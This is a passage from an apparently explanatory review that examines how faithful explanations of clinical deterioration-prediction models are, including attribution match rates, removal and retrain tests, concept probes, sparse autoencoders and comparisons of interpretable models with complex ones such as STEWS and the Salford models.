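The administrative features are inputs such as length of stay, which can never match a vital sign. The last column shows each match rate divided by the share of cases that remain after excluding those where an administrative feature ranked first. The results agree with the 75–80% that the study reports. Almost all of the gap between 48% and 73% therefore comes from how often an administrative feature ranked first. When a vital sign ranked first, it was the right one about three times in four for all three combinations. Excluding the other cases helps locate the problem, but a ward using the boosted trees would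 still see an administrative feature ranked first in more than a third of its correct alerts.

The 75% figure is hard to judge because the study doesn't compare it with the result of a simple rule. If low oxygen saturation triggered 70% of the red flags, a rule that always named oxygen saturation would match 70% of the time without using any information about the model or the patient. A rule that named the vital sign closest to its alarm limit might match more often.

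The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), reports a match between 0.47 and 0.8. The lower figure is within a percentage point of the preprint's, but the conclusion changed more. The preprint called the explanations led by vital signs potentially reliable and actionable, while the journal version concludes that explanations are "not trustworthy to guide clinical interventions", though they may help with troubleshooting a model. The stricter conclusion is better supported, given the missing comparison and the selection of cases.

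### Why a mismatch can be faithful

An attribution describes a calculation on data recorded before the trigger occurs. A good model may predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising pulse, and a faithful explanation would then name the pulse, but the study would count this as a mismatch. Temperature and the influential oxygen flow rate would count as mismatches whatever happened to the patient, because they were inputs to the models but not among the possible triggers.

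Matches are not reliable evidence of faithfulness either. Red flags depend on abnormal vital signs, so a method that highlighted the most abnormal value on the chart would often match the trigger even if the model had not used that value. The trigger also may not be the cause of the deterioration. For example, fast breathing may set off the alarm in a patient whose underlying problem is an infection.

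Brankovic and colleagues tested only correct predictions because a false alarm has no trigger to compare the explanation with. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), which compares attributions on heart tracings with the regions that diagnostic guidelines specify, also examines only patients whom the model correctly identified as having the condition. It explicitly makes no claim about faithfulness.

This restriction matters to a nurse with an alert on the screen because nobody knows yet whether the alert is correct. One of the networks of Kotula and colleagues reached a precision of 12.5%. At that precision, a match rate of 73% among correct alerts would mean that about 9 in 100 alerts name the vital sign that later triggers an alarm. The study offers no evidence about the explanations for the 87 or 88 false alerts.

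### Features that record care

In the preprint's ward data, length of stay was among the top five features for every combination of model and explanation method. The number of recorded vital signs was also in the top five for every model except logistic regression. Brankovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in their companion study, where deep Taylor decomposition also ranked the number of logged bedside events third. They describe these counts as metadata of bedside activity, which indicate that a patient is already receiving more care.

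The attribution methods are probably not the reason the counts appear important. The companion study also trained a logistic regression on the same kind of data. This model is a weighted sum, so its weights can be read directly. The largest weight was on length of stay, and the third and fourth largest were on the numbers of blood pressure and breathing rate readings.

One likely reason is that the number of checks, like an order for a lactate test, reflects the staff's concern. Staff may learn little from an alert based on this concern, even if the alert is correct.

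The definition of the outcome may add to the effect, because the system can record an abnormal vital sign only if someone measures it. If two patients are equally ill, the one checked every hour is more likely to have a red flag on record by the end of the period than the one checked every eight hours. The number of past checks could predict red flags for this reason alone.

Neither study tested these explanations against the alternatives. Frequent checks may also be routine after an operation, and a long stay may reflect chronic illness. Developers could retrain the model without the counts and see how much accuracy it loses, or compare patients who have the same vital signs but different numbers of readings. The answer would matter if a hospital introduced continuous monitors, because the number of readings would jump for every patient and the risk scores might change even if nobody's condition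 had.

The match rates do not fully separate a patient's physiology from the care the patient received. Brankovic and colleagues treated the number of readings of a vital sign as a version of that vital sign. An explanation that ranked the number of blood pressure readings first therefore matched a trigger of low blood pressure, even though the model might have been responding to how often a nurse came to the bedside.

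### When methods disagree

In the preprint's ward data, the explanations agreed on the top factor in 84% of cases, on the top two (ignoring order) in 20%, and on the top three in under 3%. In the study's other prediction task, readmissions to a children's hospital, they agreed on the top factor in 55% of cases and on the top two in under 1%.

The drop is steep partly because many features are closely related. Current and minimum oxygen saturation count as different features, so a list containing one disagrees with a list containing the other, although a nurse would act on both in the same way. The disagreement still matters for design, because a list of three factors is a natural choice for a screen. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed such lists to 14 intensive-care clinicians, who were not much bothered by disagreement as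 long as the alerts were accurate. In one of the cases they saw, one method's top factor matched the trigger, but none of the other method's three factors did.

The 84% agreement on the top factor is hard to reconcile with the match rates. Two explanations with the same top factor must either both match the trigger or both miss it. If the boosted trees matched in 48% of cases and deep Taylor decomposition in 73% of the same cases, their top factors differed in at least 25%. The shares of administrative features, 37% and 2.7%, raise that minimum to 34%, so the methods could have agreed in at most 66% of cases. Grouping the versions of each vital sign should have raised agreement, but the study reports that it fell to 82%. The percentages may come from different sets of patients. Until that is clear, the 84% figure is weak evidence that the choice of method hardly matters for the top factor.

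The comparison also mixes two kinds of disagreement that *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes. Different methods can disagree about one model, or one method can explain two models differently even though they make the same predictions. The match rates roughly separate the two. Switching from SHAP to deep Taylor decomposition on the same type of network raised the match rate from 69% to 73%, while keeping SHAP and switching from the network to boosted trees lowered it to 48%. In this hospital, the choice of model apparently made more difference than the choice of explanation method.

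Other studies have found that explanations can differ both between methods and between models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and LIME on four real-world datasets and found that they often contradicted each other. LIME fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs on altered versions of one record. KernelSHAP works similarly but weights the altered versions differently. Stenwig and colleagues applied SHAP to several models that predict deaths in intensive care. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, the resulting rankings of variables often differed from one another and from established medical knowledge.

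Two explanation methods can disagree and each be correct by its own rule. If a normal temperature lowers the risk, SHAP can rank it near the top, while deep Taylor decomposition can leave it out because it gives no negative attributions. Agreement between methods does not prove much either, because integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed exactly on the three toy models *f*, *g* and *h*, yet their attributions did not distinguish the models.

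Brankovic and colleagues propose that clinicians should trust explanations only if sufficiently different methods agree, changing the inputs changes the model's output, and the results match what happens to patients. Their study did not test how the output responds to changed inputs, but other researchers have done so on intensive-care data.

### Removing inputs and watching the score

A removal test takes away the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. This fall is called comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall when only those top features remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sarpong and Commey trace both terms to DeYoung and colleagues.

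The original toy model *f* gives the patient with abnormal breathing and abnormal lactate a risk of 73%. If breathing ranks first, removing it by setting it to normal cuts the risk to 12%, so comprehensiveness is 61 percentage points. Keeping only breathing leaves a risk of 27%, so sufficiency is 46 points. If lactate ranks first, comprehensiveness is 46 points and sufficiency is 61. The ranking that puts breathing first rightly scores better, but even its sufficiency is poor because much of the risk depends on both abnormalities together. The size of the bars doesn't affect the scores, so attributions of 2 and 1 do as well as attributions of 200 and 1.

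In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) credit Samek and colleagues with the original version of these tests, which replaces an image's pixels in order of importance, and Schlegel and colleagues with first applying them to time series. Mercier and colleagues later applied further measures and found that no attribution method was best on all of them.

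Another early check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the network learned about the task, so its saliency maps should change completely. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* reports that maps from such networks can look similar to those from trained ones. A map may therefore show mostly the shape of the input. On a hospital display, large dots on abnormal readings would look sensible to a doctor whether or not the network had learned anything from those readings, so developers could run this check before asking doctors for their opinion.

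### A comparison of six methods on hospital records

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran removal tests on MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They used diagnosis codes and laboratory results, with their timing, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. They then explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

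They combined the two measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). For the toy patient, the score is 0.61 × 0.54 = 0.33 when breathing is ranked first and 0.46 × 0.39 = 0.18 when lactate is ranked first. They also scored a random ranking, which any useful method should outscore.

| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 pairs | 4 of 6 |
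| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Chefer's method weights a network's attention by its gradients, so it works only on the two networks with attention. DeepLIFT supplies the multipliers that DeepSHAP uses, and GIM is a modified gradient method designed for language models. Three of the six methods sometimes did worse than picking features at random, but their displays would look just as orderly.

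Integrated gradients is the safest choice on this evidence, since it beat the random ranking in every test and lost to few rivals. The case for Chefer's method over integrated gradients is weaker than the study suggests. If the two were equally good, Chefer's method would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time, and a table of wins does not show how large they were.

Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP and LIME computationally infeasible because explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. That is a serious obstacle for a developer auditing a whole population, but 300 hours is about 8 seconds per patient, which is acceptable for a display that explains one alert at a time. The better reason to avoid LIME on a ward is that it performed worse than the random ranking in three pairs.

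### Whether attention helped

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful basis for explanations when used properly. Chefer's method ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, with similar or better faithfulness. This result fits the earlier finding that attention multiplied by its gradient ranks words better than attention alone. The study did not include plain attention among its six methods, so it does not show whether heat maps of attention weights, such as those of DeepSOFA, are faithful.

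Adding attention to a network also had drawbacks. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, all on networks with attention. Adding attention to StageNet changed its performance little in predicting deaths (AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.944) and length of stay (accuracy fell from 59% to 58%), but its F1 score for ketoacidosis fell from 0.17 to 0.06. The transformer, which relies on attention throughout, predicted length of stay with an accuracy of only 24%.

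Chefer's method did less well on that transformer, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to the network's poor training. The result also raises concern about the method, because a faithful explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one, and clinicians need such an explanation most when the model is wrong.

### Altered records that no patient could have

Like Shapley values, removal tests rely on altered records that may not resemble any real patient. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of such tests on time series. If removing a measurement lowers the score, the measurement may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to an unrealistic record. The heart-tracing study avoided removal tests because cutting a piece out of a tracing changes its shape as well as its content.

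Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, show how much the results of removal tests depend on what replaces the removed value. They used the first 48 hours of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV and its predecessor MIMIC-III, with more than 130 variables, and ran each test under three rules. For example, to remove a lactate result from 3 a.m., they deleted it, replaced it with the median lactate of the training patients, or replaced it with the same patient's nearest other lactate result. The table gives the average change in the prediction for one of their five networks, a transformer, where a larger change is better.

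| Method | Deleted | Median of patients | Patient's nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Attention did clearly better than integrated gradients when the researchers deleted results, and slightly worse under the other two rules. On another of the networks, a method called DynaMask scored 0.252 under deletion, more than twice the score of any other method, but it scored only half as much as integrated gradients under the rule that uses the patient's nearest values. A developer could make either method look better by choosing the rule.

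The rules differ because they remove different information. Deleting a lactate result also deletes the fact that someone ordered the test, so if the model uses test orders as a sign of staff concern, its prediction will change even if the value was unimportant. Replacing the result with the median removes the value but keeps the record that the test was ordered. Replacing it with the patient's nearest value keeps that record and usually the approximate level, so it mainly removes a recent change. Yeo and colleagues prefer this last rule as the most realistic. But if a patient's lactate has been high all day, the rule replaces one high value with another, and the prediction hardly changes even if the model relies heavily on high lactate.

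The rule for replacing removed values can also favour explanation methods that use a similar rule. TimeSHAP replaces the values it hides with averages, and on all five networks it did best relative to a random ranking when the test used medians. Developers who publish a removal test should therefore name the replacement rule and preferably report results for several rules.

### Tests that work for one group of patients only

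Baer and colleagues found a related problem in time series from engines, electrical devices and chip manufacturing. A removal test could work well for examples of one class and hardly at all for those of another. They suggest that a network learns to associate a replacement value such as zero with one of the classes, so inserting zeros strengthens the prediction of that class even if the explanation has correctly found the important inputs.

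Tests that replace a measurement in an early-warning score to see whether the predicted risk changes usually substitute a normal or typical value, which a model will associate with patients who stay well. Replacing a fast pulse with a normal one can lower a high predicted risk. If a patient's risk is low because every measurement is normal, the same replacement changes nothing, so the test cannot show whether the explanation is good. Averaging over all patients hides this difference. In an example from Baer and colleagues, a perfect score of 1 in one class and a score of 0 in the other average to 0.5. Since patients who deteriorate are rare, developers should report results for them separately.

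### Retraining the model on what is left

One remedy for strange records is to remove the features from every patient's record and train a new model, which learns to deal with the gaps. Hooker and colleagues introduced this remove-and-retrain test in 2019. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* reports that they found many popular explanation methods ranked features no better than chance.

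Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, applied it to several intensive-care models that explain themselves through attention. They kept the half of each patient's data that a model's explanation ranked highest, the half it ranked lowest, or a random half, and retrained each time. These are the AUROCs for predicting deaths:

| Data kept | RETAIN | GARLIC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.831 | 0.864 |
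| Top half | 0.770 | 0.856 |
| Random half | 0.729 | 0.747 |
| Bottom half | 0.762 | 0.711 |

GARLIC, the researchers' own model, gives the expected order and predicts almost as well from the top half of the data as from all of it. For RETAIN, an older attention model, the supposedly least important half predicts deaths nearly as well as the most important half. Oddly, both halves do better than a random half. This may be partly because the model's own ranking determines which cells are kept, so the pattern of gaps can carry information about its prediction. RETAIN still passed Wang and colleagues' statistical test for the expected order, so a reader who saw only the p-value would miss the problem.

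Retraining also produces a new model, which may use different information from the original. On the extreme ward where breathing and lactate are always abnormal together, the model 3*b* uses only breathing. If a researcher removes breathing and retrains, the new model uses lactate and predicts just as well. The test would suggest that breathing was unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Remove-and-retrain therefore shows whether an explanation finds information that is hard to replace. A hospital that wants to know what its present model does has to test that model on altered records, with all the difficulties they bring.

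### Both tests on the same explanations

Yeo and colleagues also compared their explanations with patient records. They used SOFA, an organ-failure score, to mark which measurements were clinically severe, then calculated how often an explanation ranked a severe measurement above a non-severe one. Random attributions scored 0.50. Across the five networks, TimeSHAP scored between 0.51 and 0.52 and integrated gradients between 0.55 and 0.60. The best result for any established method was 0.63.

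These results are poor if a display is meant to draw attention to severe readings, which a feature display could do directly. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are unfaithful to the model, because SOFA is a coarse standard and Yeo and colleagues were predicting readmissions and long stays as well as deaths. Measurements that are not severe may help predict those outcomes.

The two tests can also favour different methods. On a network called STraTS, WinIT, which scores the effect of removing features over windows of time, agreed best with SOFA, at 0.62, but scored 0.032 in the removal test with the patient's nearest values. Integrated gradients agreed less well with SOFA, at 0.58, but scored 0.067 in the same removal test. A panel of doctors choosing by clinical severity would probably prefer WinIT, although its top-ranked measurements had about half as much effect on the model's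 predictions as those of integrated gradients.

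## Evidence from inside the network and from simpler models

Attributions and removal tests relate a network's inputs to its outputs without examining the hidden layers in between. Some researchers have searched those layers for clinical concepts, such as infection, that no single measurement records. Others argue that hospitals should instead use models simple enough to read in full.

### Testing for a clinical concept

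A concept test checks whether a network's hidden layers distinguish patients who fit a concept from those who don't, and whether the score depends on that difference. Kim and colleagues developed it for images. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to hospital records that change over time.

Suppose the toy model *f* has three hidden units. The first, $a_1$, copies *b*, and the second, $a_2$, computes max(0, *b* + *l* − 1). The third, $a_3$, is 1 if the patient is receiving antibiotics, but the score ignores it:

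$$f = a_1 + 2a_2 + 0\,a_3.$$

To test for the concept "on antibiotics", a researcher selects patients who are receiving them and similar patients who are not, and records the activity of the hidden units in both groups. A linear classifier then finds the direction *v* that best separates the groups, here (0, 0, 1). The last step is to measure how fast the score changes as the activity moves in that direction:

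$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla f \cdot v = (1, 2, 0)\cdot(0, 0, 1) = 0.$$

The classifier separates the groups perfectly, so the network encodes antibiotic use, but the score does not depend on it. If the researcher instead compares patients who have both abnormalities with patients who have only abnormal breathing, the direction is (0, 1, 0) and the sensitivity is 2. This sensitivity is the combined effect, which bars of 2 for breathing and 1 for lactate do not show.

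The result depends on choosing comparable patients. If everyone in the antibiotics group had both abnormalities and the controls had only abnormal breathing, the direction would be (0, 1, 1)/√2 and the sensitivity would be about 1.4. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that antibiotics affect the score. Mincu and colleagues therefore matched their groups on age, sex, length of admission, time until kidney injury and death in hospital.

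Their recurrent network used 70,770 features from MIMIC-III to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.80. They tested four concepts:

| Concept | Groups compared | Direction found | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | patients with and without it | yes, with high accuracy | raised it throughout |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | kidney injury with and without earlier use | yes, less accurately | small |
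| Antibiotics | kidney injury with and without earlier use | yes, 61–65% accuracy | some |
| Sex | women and men with kidney injury | no | not reported |

The first test is deliberately circular and shows only that the method works. The antibiotics test is more informative, because Mincu and colleagues used these drugs as a sign of infection, a known risk factor for kidney injury. But the classifier was right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The direction might also represent the staff's suspicion of infection, or harm that some antibiotics do to the kidneys.

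Sex was not an input, and the researchers found no direction for it. They note that this does not prove the network ignores sex, since the groups may have been too varied or the time window badly chosen. They also warn of confirmation bias, because a user can keep adjusting the groups until a concept appears.

For comparison, they ranked the network's features with two attribution methods. Serum creatinine is the only feature that appears in both published top-15 lists. The first entry is a warming blanket in one list and a vitamin given to dialysis patients in the other, and neither helps a doctor understand much about why kidneys fail.

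The first half of a concept test is to train a classifier, called a probe, on hidden activity. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which studies language models that read discharge summaries, uses probes only as a baseline. This is partly because a model may never use the information that a probe finds, as with the antibiotics unit above.

### Patterns that the network has learned

Concept tests and probes can detect only the concepts that someone chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find recurring patterns in the first network's hidden activity, without a preset list of concepts. It is useful because a pattern can span many hidden units and share those units with other patterns.

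Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied this method to a transformer with 14.5 million adjustable numbers. For each event in a patient's record, the hidden activity *h* is a list of 384 numbers. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_1 h + c_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 z + c_2.$$

TopK keeps the 16 largest of the 3,072 entries in the list *z* and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *c* to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to *h* as possible. If training succeeds, the network's activity at each event is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and researchers can look up which events activate each pattern.

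In the first layer, 46% of the dictionary entries responded to a single type of event. By the sixth layer, the average entry responded to about 30 types. One entry, the strongest single predictor of death, combined high troponin (a sign of damage to the heart muscle) with a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to three classes of sedative that ventilated patients often receive together, so it reflected treatment more than illness.

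These patterns were unstable. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the entries in the sixth layer reappeared in similar form. Displays based on different runs would therefore describe the same network in different terms.

The dictionary also lost information. The table lists AUROCs for predicting hospital deaths with a weighted sum of each kind of input from the first 48 hours. The eICU database covers 208 hospitals.

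| Input to the weighted sum | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| The network's full hidden activity | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| Dictionary entries | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Counts of each type of event | 0.864 | 0.827 |

On MIMIC-IV, the dictionary did worse than counting events. Sainsbury and colleagues also switched off entries for slow blood clotting and measured whether the network still linked the drug warfarin to it. In three of four experiments, the effect was larger than the average for random entries, but in all four it stayed within the range that random entries produced. It is therefore unclear whether the network's predictions depend on the patterns in the way their names suggest.

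Yeo and colleagues, who used removal tests to compare several attribution methods, also designed an autoencoder for intensive-care data. Each of its 1,280 entries has a short list of measurements and up to four time windows, and a separate selector picks the entries that matter for a patient's prediction. In the removal test that substitutes the patient's nearest values, the autoencoder outscored every attribution method on four of five networks. On the transformer, replacing the values it identified changed the prediction by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.060 for integrated gradients. The exception was STraTS, where the change was only 0.016, compared with 0.067.

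The researchers had trained the selector to find entries whose removal changes the prediction, which probably helped it in this test. That training can't fully explain the result, because similar training without the dictionary scored only 0.038. The entries were also fairly reproducible. When the researchers retrained everything, matched entries shared 77% of their measurements.

A language model named the entries from example patients, and four clinicians gave a sample of 30 names average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The patterns look tidy partly because training rewarded entries confined to a single organ system. Without the time windows and this organisation by organ system, a measure of how well entries were confined to one system fell from 92% to 37%, while faithfulness hardly changed. Clinicians therefore can't infer from a neat "respiratory failure" pattern that the network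 itself keeps the organ systems so separate.

Another way to make the patterns readable is to name them before they enter the network. The transformer in *INTERVenE* (2026) receives states and trends, such as "severe hypoalbuminaemia" (very low albumin) or a falling liver enzyme, instead of raw values. Across 300 patients, very low albumin contributed most to predictions of death, while the falling enzyme lowered the predicted risk. Unlike Lauritsen's timeline, this attribution distinguishes a low value from a falling one and shows whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

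### Forcing the prediction through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the patient's data, then predicts the outcome from those concepts. A doctor can inspect the concept values, correct one, and see how the outcome prediction changes.

Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, in the records of 1,953 intensive-care patients. The model turns 21 inputs into 14 concepts, such as the SOFA score for each organ, and trains both steps together by minimising

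$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}.$$

Each *L* measures an error, and *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. The first term rewards any concept value that improves the diagnosis, even if it describes the concept less accurately, which causes concept leakage. For example, the model might output 0.7 for "severe lung disease" in one patient and 0.8 in another. A doctor would read both values as "probably severe", but the difference could carry information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to lung disease.

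To reduce leakage, Narain and colleagues added concepts that a language model extracted from clinical notes, such as pneumonia or heart failure. In 50 new patients, 21 of whom had the syndrome, the number detected rose from 12 (57%) to 20 (95%). They argue that the notes are less prone to leakage because the people who wrote them were not involved in labelling the patients. But the expert who labelled the patients had read these kinds of notes, and one added concept was the language model's own assessment of whether the patient had the syndrome. The model also relied on discharge summaries, so it could not have given a warning during the stay.

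The experiments on correcting concepts are also hard to interpret. In the version without notes, replacing concepts with their true values fixed 24 of 77 missed cases, while replacing them with the average patient's values fixed 26. Narain and colleagues edited concepts only for patients they knew the model had misclassified, so almost any large change could help. In the version with notes, true values fixed 45 of 55 false positives and averages fixed only 10, which is better evidence that the content of the concepts mattered. They did not test whether a doctor could tell which patients needed a correction.

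Most bottleneck models need someone to label the concepts in the training data. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a method that learns concepts from unlabeled recordings, but someone must then work out what those concepts mean. Such methods can be tested on data whose concepts are already known. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses an artificial early-warning task built from MIMIC-III, in which a patient needs attention if at least two of five vital signs cross a threshold. A method gets credit for a concept only if its version matches the known one with an F1 score of at least 0.9. Real deterioration follows no such rule, so a method that succeeded on this task would still need testing on real deterioration.

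None of these studies showed clinicians concepts from inside a network as part of an early-warning display. Yeo and colleagues came closest, by having four clinicians compare 50 pairs of written explanations. In each pair, one explanation was based on dictionary entries and the other on integrated gradients. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred the dictionary explanations for their clinical reasoning and usefulness, and were about evenly split on faithfulness. However, nobody can judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation. The dictionary explanations lost their clear advantage when the researchers removed the names of the entries.

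### Rudin's case for models that can be read whole

Because the inside of a network is hard to describe, a hospital could instead use a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this should be the normal choice when mistakes are serious. An explanation cannot match a complicated model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

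This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one, and Shapley values do not do this. The bars of 2 and 1 are exactly correct under the definition of Shapley values, yet three different models would produce them. Rudin accepts that such methods can produce useful summaries of a model's predictions, but objects to calling them explanations.

Rudin also argues that doctors need to combine a score with facts that are not in the database. Doctors can see that NEWS2 does not include creatinine, so a doctor who knows that a patient's creatinine has doubled can treat the patient as sicker than the score indicates. With a black-box model, the doctor cannot tell whether the score already includes creatinine.

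Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable, at least when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy much more. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be.

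### STEWS: a sepsis model turned into points

In *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) tested whether simplifying a model makes it less accurate. They trained a logistic regression on vital signs, age and sex from 51,712 hospital admissions in Utah. They divided each input into five ranges, gave each range a weight, and converted the weights into whole-number points to create STEWS, the Sepsis Temporal Early Warning Score.

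The conversion divides every weight by the smallest one and rounds the result. Weights of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.46 become 1, 2.4 and 4.6, which round to 1, 2 and 5 points. If necessary, a further step rescales the points to between −5 and 5. A nurse can add the points up, but rounding makes the second range count for slightly less than it did in the regression and the third for slightly more.

At thresholds that caught 90% of the hours before sepsis, STEWS and the regression both had a precision of 0.051. Kotter and colleagues conclude that the conversion did not reduce performance. However, 5% of the hours in their test data preceded sepsis by design, so an alarm that sounded every hour would have a precision of 0.050.

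When set to catch 90% of the hours before sepsis, each model also flagged about 88% of the other hours. The two models were equivalent, but both were so inaccurate that the rounding could hardly have made them worse.

Two older scores did slightly better, with precisions of 0.053 for NEWS and 0.067 for SIRS, a short checklist for signs of inflammation. Kotter and colleagues had data from only 301 patients with sepsis. They also retrained STEWS for each of 96 test runs, with different inputs and points each time, so there is no single STEWS chart that a ward could use. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a regression tends to make it less accurate, but Kotter's study is too weak a test to confirm or refute this. It also provides no evidence about deep networks, because it used a logistic regression, which is already fairly transparent.

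### Transparent models against NEWS2 and complex models

In *Predicting acute clinical deterioration with interpretable machine learning*, Boulitsakis Logothetis, Green and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison, using 118,886 emergency admissions to Salford Royal Hospital in England. They predicted death or critical care within 24 hours using logistic regression and boosted trees, which add up the results of many decision trees and are too large to read in full. The table shows average precision, and each row adds inputs to those in the row above.

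| Inputs | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| + age, sex and other observations | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| + blood tests | 0.260 | 0.314 |
| + clinical notes | 0.264 | 0.326 |
| + triage decisions and use of services | 0.480 | 0.513 |

The trees were better than the regression in every row, but the choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. With all inputs, and thresholds set to catch about 40% of events as NEWS2 does at 5 points, 63% of the regression's alerts were correct, compared with 64% for the trees and 18% for NEWS2. The regression, which is the more transparent model, trailed the trees by more at thresholds that caught 60% of events, where 27% of its alerts were correct, compared with 34% for the trees and 9% for NEWS2.

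These results mostly support Rudin, but a regression with weights for many complaints and hospital specialties is not easy to read. A nurse can look up any weight, but could not keep them all in mind the way they can with the seven items of NEWS2.

Watson and colleagues later added deep networks at the same hospital and found the large gap in average precision between trees and a transformer on basic features. Their full results make it harder to attribute that gap to the type of model. BERT is a transformer trained on general text, and BioClinicalBERT is BERT trained further on clinical notes.

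| Inputs | Boosted trees | BioClinicalBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic table | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Extended table | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Basic table and triage notes | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Extended table and triage notes | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

On the basic table, one transformer did twice as well as the trees and the other did worse than them. Giving BioClinicalBERT more measurements lowered its result from 0.80 to 0.66, which suggests that its training was unstable. The strongest evidence for a complex model is in the last two rows, where it reads the triage notes directly and the trees receive only a numerical summary of them. Watson and colleagues did not test a transparent model, though a word-counting regression had nearly matched a recurrent network on the hospital notes that Jain and colleagues studied.

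The intensive-care results of Sainsbury and colleagues favour the deep network more clearly. A weighted sum of its hidden activity outperformed a weighted sum of event counts by about 0.05 on both databases. Event counts ignore order and timing, so a transparent model that includes well-chosen trends might close part of that gap. The evidence doesn't support a general rule about how much predictive performance a transparent model loses, and a hospital can find out only by fitting both kinds of model to its own data.

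### What a visible weight leaves unexplained

In the Salford regression, the weight for age is negative, so being older lowers the predicted risk. Reading the weight does not explain why. The boosted trees learned the same relationship, so it probably comes from the data. Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues suggest that it arises partly because patients aged 80 and over came to the emergency department often but had the lowest rate of critical events within 24 hours. Those events include admission to critical care, so another possible reason is that doctors send very frail patients there less often.

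Other weights reflect decisions by staff. Referral to same-day emergency care lowers the predicted risk, presumably because staff refer patients who seem well enough to go home. Being recorded as lying down raises it, and at Salford this means staff judged that the patient would definitely need a bed. Moving such a patient to a chair would lower the score without making the patient safer.

A weight also depends on the form of the model. In a plain weighted sum, risk can only rise or fall steadily with temperature, although both 34 °C and 40 °C are dangerous. The regression improved when the Salford researchers replaced the vital signs with NEWS2 points, which for temperature are high at both extremes.

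Rudin distinguishes between understanding how a model works and understanding how the world works, and a transparent model offers only the first. At Salford, it lets a doctor notice the negative weight for age and object to it. To decide whether to correct that weight, the hospital would have to find out why so few of its oldest patients died or went to critical care on the first day, and the model doesn't contain that information.

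## Whether clinicians understand the displays and what they ask for

Researchers have studied how clinicians see these displays through interviews, preference surveys and comprehension tests. Interviews can show what clinicians want and why, but a dozen are too few to show how common a view is. Surveys measure which display clinicians like, and they can like one that explains the score wrongly. They can also misread a faithful explanation. Only a comprehension test, which checks answers against a key, can show that someone has understood a display, and only on the points its questions cover.

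### Criteria from ten interviews in Toronto

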